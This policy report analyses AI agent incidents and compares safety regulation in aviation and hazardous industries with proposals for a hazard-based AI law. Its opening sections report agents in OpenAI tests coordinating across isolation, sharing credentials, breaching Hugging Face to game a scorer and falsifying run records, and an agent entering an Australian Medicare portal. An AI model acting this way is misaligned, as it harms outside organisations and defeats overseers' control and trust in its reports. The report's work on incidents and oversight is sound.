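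OpenAI's remedies are mostly changes to the control structure. The company plans to define which teams must respond when a model misbehaves and who may decide to pause the work. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something serious, and it expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30. Even an hour may be too long. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first drew confidential data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July and had shared Hugging Face credentials with other agents by 05:04, 26 minutes later. The new procedure therefore depends on catching agents' preparations before a breach. OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before this one, but that estimate is probably generous because its engineers improved the monitoring with hindsight.

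### The model's share and the company's share

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account of what the agents did. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and two of its staff carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Some of them joined the attack after writing in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

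The models behaved badly, and no customer or employee had asked them to. OpenAI found that its training had contributed. In at least one training run behind the main model, agents probed parts of their environment that they had no reason to touch. They did this more often as the run went on, and were sometimes rewarded for it. The main model, an internal prototype, did far more of the damage than GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model in the same tests. Better training might have prevented the attacks.

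The test itself also contributed. Its 898 tasks included 198 (22 per cent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI also let some agents work for much longer than its products allow, and agents that worked longer were more likely to join in. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software used in its commercial products, attempts to break into the surrounding infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some preliminary experiments. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this result, and OpenAI has an interest in it because it suggests that its products are safe. If it holds, the same model was far more dangerous in one setup than in another, as the safety engineers would expect.

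A low rate of misconduct would not have been enough by itself, however, because of the number of agents. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands, that a single agent set up the main message board, and that more than 50 others had joined it within a few hours. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would ever start such a board, and that OpenAI runs 30,000 agents. If each acts independently at first, the chance that at least one of them starts a board is

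1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 0.95

or 95 per cent. An evaluator who tested 1,000 separate agents would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Whether one bad agent stays alone or recruits hundreds depends on whether the agents can reach one another, and that is a fact about the company's network rather than about the model.

The investigators reported less about OpenAI's part because OpenAI set the scope of their work, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the company's own handling of the matter. The account of who knew what in May, June and July therefore comes from OpenAI alone. The investigators spent six days on its premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, although METR reports that it removed nothing important without a note saying so.

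Anthropic had similar trouble. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with some breaches as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A misconfigured evaluation is an error in the test setup, whatever the model then does. But The Decoder reports, citing METR, that Anthropic has also described agents that left their sandboxes to cheat, which is closer to the misconduct at OpenAI. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and it wants companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the causes of the worst.

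### Had anyone foreseen it?

Developers had already seen this kind of behaviour in their models. Carlucci and colleagues cite a March 2026 post in which OpenAI reported that its monitors had caught agents calling on other copies of the same model to get round a restriction. They also cite an April risk report in which Anthropic conceded that "models will discover unmonitored channels". People who study models had therefore identified the danger in general terms, but OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model would attack the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym only after the attack. ExploitGym itself measured whether a model could break into systems, but did not test whether it would break into systems it was not meant to attack.

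The hazard analysis did better in some respects. It listed the hazard that a company's safeguards do not match the real abilities of the model it is using. It also listed an unsafe control action in which safety staff stop an agent too late, because the procedure is slow or a signal never reaches them. Both happened in July. The analysis also found a gap over who may pause a model, and OpenAI plans to settle who takes that decision. These findings are fairly general, though, and would fit many accidents. Naming someone to pause the model might not have helped on 27 June, since staff considered stopping the run but misjudged how serious the problem was.

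The analysis also missed some important features of the attack. The four researchers modelled an agent that helps engineers write code, because that is what the companies had described. The attack came from agents in a test, and OpenAI says its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on coding, not research work of this kind. The 99.9 per cent figure therefore did not mean protection in this case. An analysis based on what companies publish will tend to miss the same things they do. The researchers also drew the system boundary around the developer and listed losses from its point of view, leaving society's losses to a higher level of analysis, but the main victim in July was another company. OpenAI's account also shows little sign of the slow loosening that the FRAM analysis predicted. The company's controls seem to have been too weak for these models from the start.

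### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved non-public data there. OpenAI told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information.

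The model's behavior was probably more to blame here than in the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had set an ordinary research task and had not asked for any hacking. But the arrangements explain why the Australian government took so long to hear about the incident.

| Stage | Dates (2026) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
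| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email until the prime minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The first delay occurred because OpenAI did not detect the intrusion at the time. It found it later, when it reviewed billions of past runs. The second delay was a choice, or at least a lack of urgency, and OpenAI has since apologised for it. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* quotes the company's explanation that it did not intend the activity, and reports that OpenAI's agents had also interacted in unintended ways with at least three other Australian services, which provided crime, health and fire data.

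The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay. OpenAI wrote to the Services Australia inbox where the public reports security flaws, which the agency checked once a day. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, treated it as a possible vulnerability, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. These steps were sensible for an ordinary tip from the public, but nobody had planned for an AI company reporting that its own agent was the intruder. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public later that month and said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

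### Which reporting duties applied

California's SB 53 was in force throughout, but neither case is known to have injured anybody, so on a plain reading OpenAI did not have to report either as a loss of control. The law's clause on deception fits the July attack better. METR found that agents tried to falsify the records of their own runs to fool the scorer. They succeeded in places in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. ExploitGym tests hacking, not deception, so the law's exception for deception tests might not apply. A prosecutor would still have to prove the clause's other conditions, and OpenAI says it found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers.

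New York's law was not yet in force. Whether the EU's law applied is less clear. Its duties fall on companies that put a model on the European market, and OpenAI did not intend to release the prototype that did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can buy, also took part.

Even if the incident had been reportable, the people affected might not have learned of it. Under SB 53, a report on the Medicare portal would have gone to the California government, not the Australian government. AI companies in Australia could decide for themselves whether to disclose such an intrusion, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, an article in the Czech technology magazine Computertrends. The Australian government has accepted a review's recommendation to require companies to report misconduct by their models immediately, and it plans to introduce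 a bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report intrusions by their agents.

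## How do aviation and other hazardous industries approve systems that contain software?

Before an airliner can carry passengers, its manufacturer must show aviation authorities how the aircraft's systems could endanger people and how rare each danger is. A government that relies on incident reports, by contrast, learns about a danger only after something has gone wrong. Laws require a similar analysis of chemical plants and offshore oil platforms. Many critics of frontier AI laws learned their trade under these regimes, which offer lessons through both their methods and their failures.

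### From the aircraft down to its parts

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States. Its main requirement for aircraft systems is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness rules, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one acceptable way to meet it.

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list what the aircraft and its systems have to do, then ask what would happen if each function stopped or started unintentionally. For example, an aircraft can usually land safely without its thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, but when one deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand in 1991, all 223 people on board died. Engineers do the assessment early and revise it as the design develops.

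Next they sort the possible failure conditions (the effects that one or more failures could have on the aircraft) into five classes by severity. More severe conditions must be rarer.

| Class | Effect | How often it may happen | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience, such as a broken entertainment screen | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Once or more in the life of each aircraft | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
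| Major | Much smaller margins or much more work; possibly injuries | Several times across a number of aircraft of the type | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths or serious injuries | A few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Never, in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 1 in a billion or less |

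The one-in-a-billion figure dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would have about a 9 per cent chance of occurring in that fleet. If there were 100 such conditions, the fleet could expect nine accidents. The FAA therefore doesn't treat the limit as a target for accidents, and meeting it isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

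Nobody could confirm a rate of one failure per billion flight hours by flying. By the rule of three, that would take three billion flight hours without the failure, and a fleet flying three million hours a year would need a thousand years to complete them. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts. If two independent channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

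This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so the FAA treats them as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are. It also requires the manufacturer to assume that any one part, however reliable, can fail on any flight, and to show that its failure would not be catastrophic.

A backup that has failed without anyone noticing is especially dangerous. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup has already failed, the part it protects may fail no more than once in a million flight hours, which keeps the chance of losing both at one in a billion per flight hour. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which amended the rules, the FAA could previously certify an aircraft in which one hidden failure plus one more would cause a catastrophe. An advisory group had recommended consistent criteria in 2010. Europe adopted them in January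 2020 and the FAA in August 2024, so even a regime that the critics admire can take 14 years to act on a known weakness.

If safety depends on the crew's response to a failure, the manufacturer must also check that the warning will appear, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can respond in time. The FAA considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of human error. Instead, once specialists agree that the crew can reasonably be expected to act, the analysis assumes that they will do so. A company that relies on a person to approve an AI system's output makes the same kind of assumption, usually with less checking.

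### Software gets a process instead of a probability

Software does not fail at random as a worn part does, so engineers have no failure rate to use in their calculations. The FAA acknowledges that testing every possible state of a complex system is impossible or impractical. It instead accepts development assurance, in which developers follow stricter standards the more dangerous a malfunction would be.

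The standard for software is DO-178C, which RTCA, an American standards organisation, first published in 1981 as DO-178. The current version dates from 2011, according to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, following the standard is an acceptable but not compulsory way to gain approval, and Europe has almost identical guidance. The standard lists objectives, activities that can meet them, and the evidence that developers should keep. Software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure is Level A and has 71 objectives. Levels B, C and D have 69, 62 and 26, and Level E, for software with no effect on safety, has none. Someone other than the author must check the work for 30 of the Level A objectives.

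Developers must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. Higher levels also require more thorough testing. Suppose a program may raise the spoilers, panels on the wing that press a landing aircraft onto its wheels, only if the wheels carry weight and are spinning. Level C requires tests that run every instruction, which one test could do. Level B also requires each decision to come out both ways, which takes two tests. At Level A, the tester must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes three: both conditions true, no weight, and no spin. If the decision depended on ten such conditions, the tester would need to test at least 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations.

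DO-178C states that none of this produces a failure rate, so engineers cannot enter Level A software in a fault tree with a failure rate of one in a billion. The approach rests on engineering judgement and a good service record. Investigators have rarely traced an airline accident to code that departed from its requirements.

A large language model could not pass this process as it stands. Its developers have no code to trace to a requirement, and they lack the near-complete understanding that Bloomfield and Rushby consider necessary for assurance at aviation's level. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, from Military & Aerospace Electronics, adds that regulators would have to assess the training data as well as the program, and retraining a model raises new certification questions.

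### Why authorities approve software as part of an aircraft

Authorities approve aircraft software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, as Rushby explained in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). The same program may need Level A in one aircraft and Level C in another that has an independent backup, so its developers cannot determine the level by themselves.

Regulators can certify some parts before an aircraft is finished. Engines and propellers have their own type certificates, which specify their operating limits. An aircraft manufacturer that buys a certified engine must still analyse how an engine failure would affect that particular aircraft. Makers of standard equipment can also get a product approved before anyone chooses an aircraft for it, but installing it requires further approval.

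Under guidance that the FAA issued in 2004, a supplier of reusable software, such as an operating system, can submit its evidence once and receive a letter listing which objectives the software has met fully, partly or not at all. Each equipment maker that uses the software then completes the remaining objectives for its own product.

These exceptions weaken the claim that nobody can approve a component separately from its system. They also suggest how an AI developer and its customers could divide the work. But no AI company has described the safe limits of a general-purpose model as precisely as an engine manufacturer can state an engine's limits on temperature, speed and thrust.

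### Laws that require analysis of a working site

Aviation authorities mostly approve an aircraft's design, and other rules cover the airlines that fly it. For chemical plants and oil platforms, the law requires a hazard analysis of the workplace.

The American rule for chemical plants, 29 CFR 1910.119, dates from 1992, eight years after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands. It applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of certain dangerous chemicals. The employer must do a process hazard analysis using HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees or a suitable equivalent, which could presumably be STPA. The team must include someone who has worked with the process and someone who knows the method. They must consider past incidents, human factors, the location of buildings, and the consequences if safeguards fail.

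The employer must update the analysis at least every five years and audit its own compliance every three. It must also review changes to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures before making them. Staffing is not on that list, so a plant that halved its control-room crew would have to review the cut only if it affected something on the list.

No official approves the analysis before the plant operates. Inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can examine it later and fine the employer, but a duty to analyse hazards does little if nobody checks the quality of the analysis. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, although the rule had covered the site for more than a decade. The US Chemical Safety Board found that OSHA had made few of the thorough inspections intended for such plants.

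Britain tightened safety regulation of offshore oil and gas after a fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988 and killed 167 people. Workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance, and the night shift started the pump without knowing this. Gas escaped and exploded. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that operators write safety cases, and regulations required them from 1992.

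Under the current version, the company that runs an installation writes the safety case and consults the workforce's safety representatives. It must show that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident and has controlled the risks. The installation may not operate until the offshore regulator accepts the safety case. The company must then follow the procedures it described, and departing from them can be a criminal offence.

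| Regime | Who writes the analysis | Who approves it | When it has to be redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airliners | Manufacturer | FAA, which lets company employees make many decisions on its behalf | For any modification, the manufacturer at least assesses the effect on the existing analysis |
| US chemical plants | Employer, with a team that includes experienced staff | Nobody in advance; OSHA may inspect | Every five years, with a review before most technical changes |
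| UK offshore installations | Operator or owner, after consulting safety representatives | Offshore regulator, before operation starts | Thorough review every five years; the regulator must accept material changes |

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation's approval process failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, the MCAS software responded to a false sensor reading by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

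Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. The software could move the horizontal tail by itself, and it relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In its functional hazard assessment, Boeing had classed unwanted movement of the tail as "major" in normal flight. That allowed the design to depend on one sensor, because the ban on single failures applies only to conditions classed as catastrophic.

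The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement as a familiar fault and counteract it within about four seconds. A congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's later simulator tests moved the tail without reproducing the sensor failure, so the test crews did not face the stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude readings that pilots faced in the accidents. Most airline pilots had never heard of MCAS, which Boeing had left out of their manual with the FAA's agreement.

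Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. It raised the limit on a single movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and let the system operate at low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general later reported that Boeing had not sent certification documents detailing this change to the FAA, and that key FAA engineers were unaware of it.

The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to approve much of the 737 MAX's design on its behalf. A panel of aviation regulators from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA had too little involvement with MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, to judge Boeing's work independently. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

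STPA would have prompted an analyst to ask when a nose-down command would be dangerous and what the pilots would believe then. But Boeing did not need STPA to know that a sensor can fail. Its main errors were that it did not test its assumption about how pilots would respond and did not update its analysis as the design changed. The FAA's reviewers were not involved closely enough in the work to catch either error.

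Boeing's revised software for the 737 MAX compares both angle-of-attack sensors, and the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The following month Congress passed an act that led the FAA to give more weight in its 2024 guidance to documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

### The quarrel over safety cases

Leveson argues that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the habit of noticing mainly the evidence for what one already believes. The bias can also occur without them, as it did with MCAS, since Boeing did not have to write a British-style safety case for that system.

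The strongest evidence for her view is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, over Afghanistan in September 2006. Fuel probably leaked onto a hot pipe after mid-air refuelling, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems handed it over with more than 40 per cent of the hazards still open and more than 30 per cent unclassified.

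Leveson prefers the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which began after the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 men in 1963. It certifies a submarine on evidence that an inspector can verify, such as the test record of a pipe joint. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost a submarine outside combat about every three years. Since the programme began, it has lost only one, which SUBSAFE had not certified. But SUBSAFE deals mainly with flooding, which engineers understand well. To collect similar evidence for a language model, inspectors would first have to know which facts matter to its safety.

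Defenders of safety cases can also cite the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He also suggested calling them "risk cases" to change their writers' attitude, but the Ministry of Defence rejected the new name, according to Feakins and colleagues, who work with the University of York's safety group. That group has long warned about what it calls paper safety, meaning documents that only approve decisions already made. In 2008 Tim Kelly, then a leading member, criticised "shelf-ware", safety cases that nobody reads once the system is in service. On this view, the argument in a safety case should be based on a log of hazards and revised until the system is retired.

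Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is Assurance 2.0, a version of the method in which authors and reviewers must look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false, and record how they dealt with each one. A defeater for the Nimrod would have been that 30 years without a fire does not rule out leaks from ageing seals. This directs reviewers' effort toward finding flaws, as Leveson wants, but only if they are independent enough to press their objections. BAE Systems' safety case had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave also criticised.

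Neither supporters nor critics of safety cases have much data. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. A controlled comparison would be hard because serious accidents are rare and an industry usually changes many things at once after a disaster.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

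Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, made safety cases for frontier AI a research programme in 2024. That October, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published Buhl and colleagues' proposal. A developer would write a safety case before a major decision, such as releasing a model, and an independent reviewer would examine it before the company's board or a regulator decided. The reviewer would assume the model was unsafe unless the argument was convincing, which partly answers Leveson's objection.

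Buhl and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sketch of a safety case, which they do not claim is sound. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million a year. The sketch relies on the inability argument and supports it with capability tests, expert opinion, outside attempts to misuse the model, and a forecast of later improvements. The developer leaves a margin for a year of expected progress and must write a new safety case when that margin runs out.

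The margin and the expiry condition are useful, but the evidence falls far short of supporting the numerical target. Aviation engineers can calculate such rates for hardware because they know how often parts fail, and they choose not to assign one to software. Capability tests have no comparable failure data behind them. A test might show that a model cannot do something dangerous, but it could not distinguish a risk of one in ten million from one in ten thousand.

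The sketch also assumes a much wider setting than an engineer would normally accept. Buhl and colleagues allow a safety case that is not tied to a particular use, and its setting may be open access for millions of users. Such a safety case could not cover prescribing in a hospital.

Feakins and colleagues find other gaps in the work that followed. One published argument cites test results to support its claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but doesn't explain why those results are enough. Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting the argument into parts, such as one for initial training, because choices at one stage affect the risks at another. Researchers at the institute implied that arguments about a company's organisation and culture matter only for weak models, but Feakins and colleagues think they matter more as models become stronger. The warnings that OpenAI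 missed during one summer support this view.

Feakins and colleagues' own example has a related weakness. It sketches an argument about two dangers, a model that gives out information on weapons and a model that deceives its developers. The argument follows controls through development, release and use, but leaves the setting and results for a developer to fill in, with placeholders such as a reduction of "X%". Both dangers are also properties of the model, so the example does not show how a safety case would treat the people and software around it.

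Some AI safety researchers share Leveson's worry without starting from her theory. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has argued that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. Both sides reject safety cases that a company writes at the end of development to justify a release.

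OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September 2026, Reuters reported. If such rules included safety cases, the value of those cases would depend heavily on who could reject them. Buhl and colleagues expected that developers and regulators would first have to build the capacity to review safety cases. Britain's offshore regulator also had to recruit specialists to review them, but it could draw on decades of experience with oil platforms.

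### Europe's aviation rules for AI

Aviation authorities have themselves not yet settled how to certify AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, and public comments closed in March 2026. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported from EASA's AI conference that the agency had not yet responded to those comments. The FAA is also developing guidance.

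EASA's proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, so the requirements depend on an AI system's role, not on how much computing power was used to train it. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular parts of aviation, such as aerodromes. In June 2026 EASA also extended its concept paper, which sets out its technical thinking, to what it calls advanced automation, including operations where the person responsible is somewhere else or nobody is present.

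One system shown at a conference in Cologne helps pilots organise information and compare their options in an emergency. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, stresses that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". After the 737 MAX crashes, a regulator would want that claim tested with real crews, under time pressure and with the AI giving bad advice. The conference programme also included research on large language models.

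## What would a law built on hazard analysis require?

Safety engineers have criticized frontier AI laws in much more detail than they have described a replacement. Their proposals are mostly principles. A legislator who wanted to enact them would have to settle questions the engineers leave open, such as who must carry out a hazard analysis, who may reject it, and what happens when the system changes.

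### What the critics propose

Bloomfield and Rushby end their two-page position paper of 2025 with four messages to policymakers:

- Aim regulation at the deployed system and its use, and encourage assurance cases for whole systems, which would extend the "model cards" that developers publish about a model alone.
- Give priority to tools and evidence that help "risk owners", the people who answer for the risk in a particular use, to understand its hazards and benefits.
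- Require or reward resilient designs, with monitoring from outside the AI, safeguards of different kinds, barriers between parts, and a safe state to fall back to.
- Concentrate on failures and misuse of AI only a little more powerful than that of 2025. The two authors regard the attention paid to distant threats to humanity's existence as a distraction that amounts to regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the rules to suit itself.

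A legislator could accept the first three messages and reject the last. The last is also harder to apply after the July attack on Hugging Face, in which existing agents escaped their developer's control. People usually discuss that danger alongside the distant threats.

Dobbe wrote in February 2025, while the EU's Code of Practice was still a draft. He expected enforcement of the AI Act to rest on product safety standards, which focus on technical measures, and argued that such standards could never be enough alone. The Code was one place to add what they left out. He also objected that the drafters had assigned technical and non-technical measures to separate working groups, since many accidents arise from interactions between the two. He gave the drafters a general direction but did not propose wording or specific duties.

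In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues distinguish between whether a control, line of authority or feedback channel exists in a developer's internal use of AI and whether it still works. A detailed enough document can show a regulator that it exists, but checking that it still works takes regular operating data, such as the share of agents' activity that monitors cover, the time from an alarm to an intervention, the amount of code that agents write compared with what reviewers can read, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules.

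Some of these figures would help an attacker, so the four researchers propose two tiers of disclosure. The public would see summary or redacted indicators. A designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or a contractor, would see the full data in confidence.

None of these critics has drafted a statute. The duties and sample clauses below combine their principles with rules from aviation, chemical plants and offshore platforms, and with parts of the existing frontier laws. The result goes beyond the critics' proposals, and they might well reject some of it.

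### Which systems, and whose duty

Frontier laws select companies by computing power and revenue. A law built on hazard analysis would instead select systems by the losses they could cause. It would cover a small model that sets insulin doses but not a frontier model that suggests film titles. Congressman Scott Franklin, quoted by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, supports the FRONTIER bill, arguing that tying coverage to large development budgets spares smaller innovators from unnecessary red tape.

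His test is also much easier to apply, because a company can add up its spending but has to use judgement about possible losses. A workable law would need a short screening question, such as what the worst result would be if the AI's output were wrong, late or missing and nobody noticed. Operators whose answer included death or serious injury would then have to do a full analysis. Boeing's classification of MCAS shows how much can depend on such an answer, so operators would have to record theirs, and an official would need the power to overrule it.

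The main duty would fall on the operator, the organisation that uses the system, because it controls staffing, procedures and the choice of task. An integrator, a company that builds a product around somebody else's model, would analyse its product and state what it assumes about the customer. The supplier would provide information about the model. Dobbe's argument about responsibility supports this division. He writes that once a malfunction is known, developers and deployers can foresee it, so they should not leave lay users to catch it. He borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a machine they had little power to control.

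Companies will try to shift their duties to others by contract, and a supplier with thousands of customers is in a strong position to do so. A law could make the duties non-transferable. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else is responsible for a harm. That may be fair in a particular case, but the Act places no duties on that other party. A small operator, such as a clinic with five staff, cannot do much analysis itself. It would have to rely on the integrator's analysis and check that the assumptions behind it hold in its own building.

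Somebody also has to decide what counts as a loss. California's legislators did this when they defined catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER bill would give part of this decision to licensed private verifiers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), they would assess whether a company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard does not require verifiers to consider whether the people who bear the risk receive the benefit; Hugging Face, for example, had little to gain from OpenAI's test.

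Under a hazard-based law, legislators could set a minimum list of losses, such as death, serious injury and the exposure of confidential records, and require operators to consult the people affected before adding to it. British offshore operators already consult their workers' safety representatives. Dobbe would also use system safety to protect fairness, privacy and the environment. Each addition makes the analysis longer, and losses that are hard to define would give a company more room to argue that it had done enough.

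### What the operator would file

The central document would be the hazard analysis, which would list losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and safety constraints. The law could accept several methods of analysis, as the American rule for chemical plants does, and specify what each must cover without naming STPA. STPA would be easier to accept now because the standards body SAE International published a standard for it in March 2025.

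The operator would also file its control structure, with a named role for every important decision. Carlucci and colleagues found four control actions for which companies' public documents named nobody, a gap that such a filing would expose. The engrossed version (a late draft) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* already comes close to this for developers. It requires the yearly auditor to assess a company's internal controls, including how the company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for them.

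A full control structure is sensitive because it could show an attacker or an AI agent which safeguards nobody is monitoring. Carlucci and colleagues note that OpenAI has acknowledged its internal coding agents can inspect the documentation and code of their own safeguards. The two-tier arrangement suits this document too, with the full version going to the reviewer and a summary to the public.

The law would next require an operating envelope, which states the conditions under which the analysis holds. For an AI system, these would include the users, the tasks, the tools and data the model can reach, the model's version, the volume of work and the number of people supervising it. California's closest requirement is that developers publish a model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Those disclosures describe a product sold to everybody, so they are too general to show staff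 in a particular workplace when they have left the envelope.

A carelessly drawn envelope would be so wide that nothing could fall outside it. If the envelope is very narrow, staff will have to cross it every day to get their work done and will soon stop paying attention to it.

### Checks, stops and changes

Bloomfield and Rushby want governments to mandate resilient designs, and a law could do this by requiring at least one safeguard against each serious hazard to work independently of the model. Where nobody knows how to build an adequate check, as may be true of an agent that does research, the operator could either find one or reduce what the AI may do without a person's approval.

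The law would also have to let someone stop the system. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER bill would protect companies that receive suspension orders. Each order would state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify it at an expedited hearing. But the power to suspend concerns imminent catastrophes and a developer's conduct, so it would not help an official who wanted one hospital to stop using an assistant until it had hired more pharmacists.

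A hazard-based law would need an official who can order a system stopped and a person on duty who can stop it within minutes. But stopping a system can also cause harm. If a hospital's ordering system goes down and nobody remembers how to prescribe on paper, patients miss their medicines. The operator would therefore have to keep a fallback and practise using it.

The operator would have to review the analysis after any change that could affect a safety constraint. These should include changes in workload as well as changes to the model, although the chemical rule leaves out staffing. If every software update required a full new analysis, operators would put off updates, including those that fix security flaws. A sensible rule would have the operator run a fixed set of tests through the whole chain after each small change, and repeat the full analysis only if the results differed or the change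 could affect a constraint.

Operating measures would detect changes that nobody announces. According to Carlucci and colleagues, Anthropic's risk report for one model described people reviewing roughly thirty summaries of agents' activity a week. If agents did twice as much work and people still read thirty summaries, the share of activity people see would halve, but the company would not need to change any document describing the procedure. Anthropic also stated that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models. A law could require the company to evaluate this and report the result.

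A measure is most useful with a limit that triggers action. Suppose a hospital plants 50 wrong drafts a week to see how many its pharmacists catch, and must cut their workload if they miss ten or more. If they catch 90 per cent on average, chance alone will trigger the cut in about one week in 40. If they catch 60 per cent, they will trigger it almost every week. A decline to 80 per cent is harder to detect, and would trigger the cut in a little more than half of weeks. The rule works only while the pharmacists can't recognise the planted drafts.

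### What the model's supplier would hand over

Operators can't analyse a system if its main component is a mystery to them. Bloomfield and Rushby ask developers to provide interfaces through which risk owners can see the evidence about a model and attach their own checks. In legal terms, a supplier's duty might cover five things:

- the kinds of failure it knows about, and the conditions that bring them on;
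- test results, with the number of trials and the version tested;
- limits, including uses for which the supplier has no evidence either way;
- a fixed output format, records of what the model did, and a way to connect outside checks;
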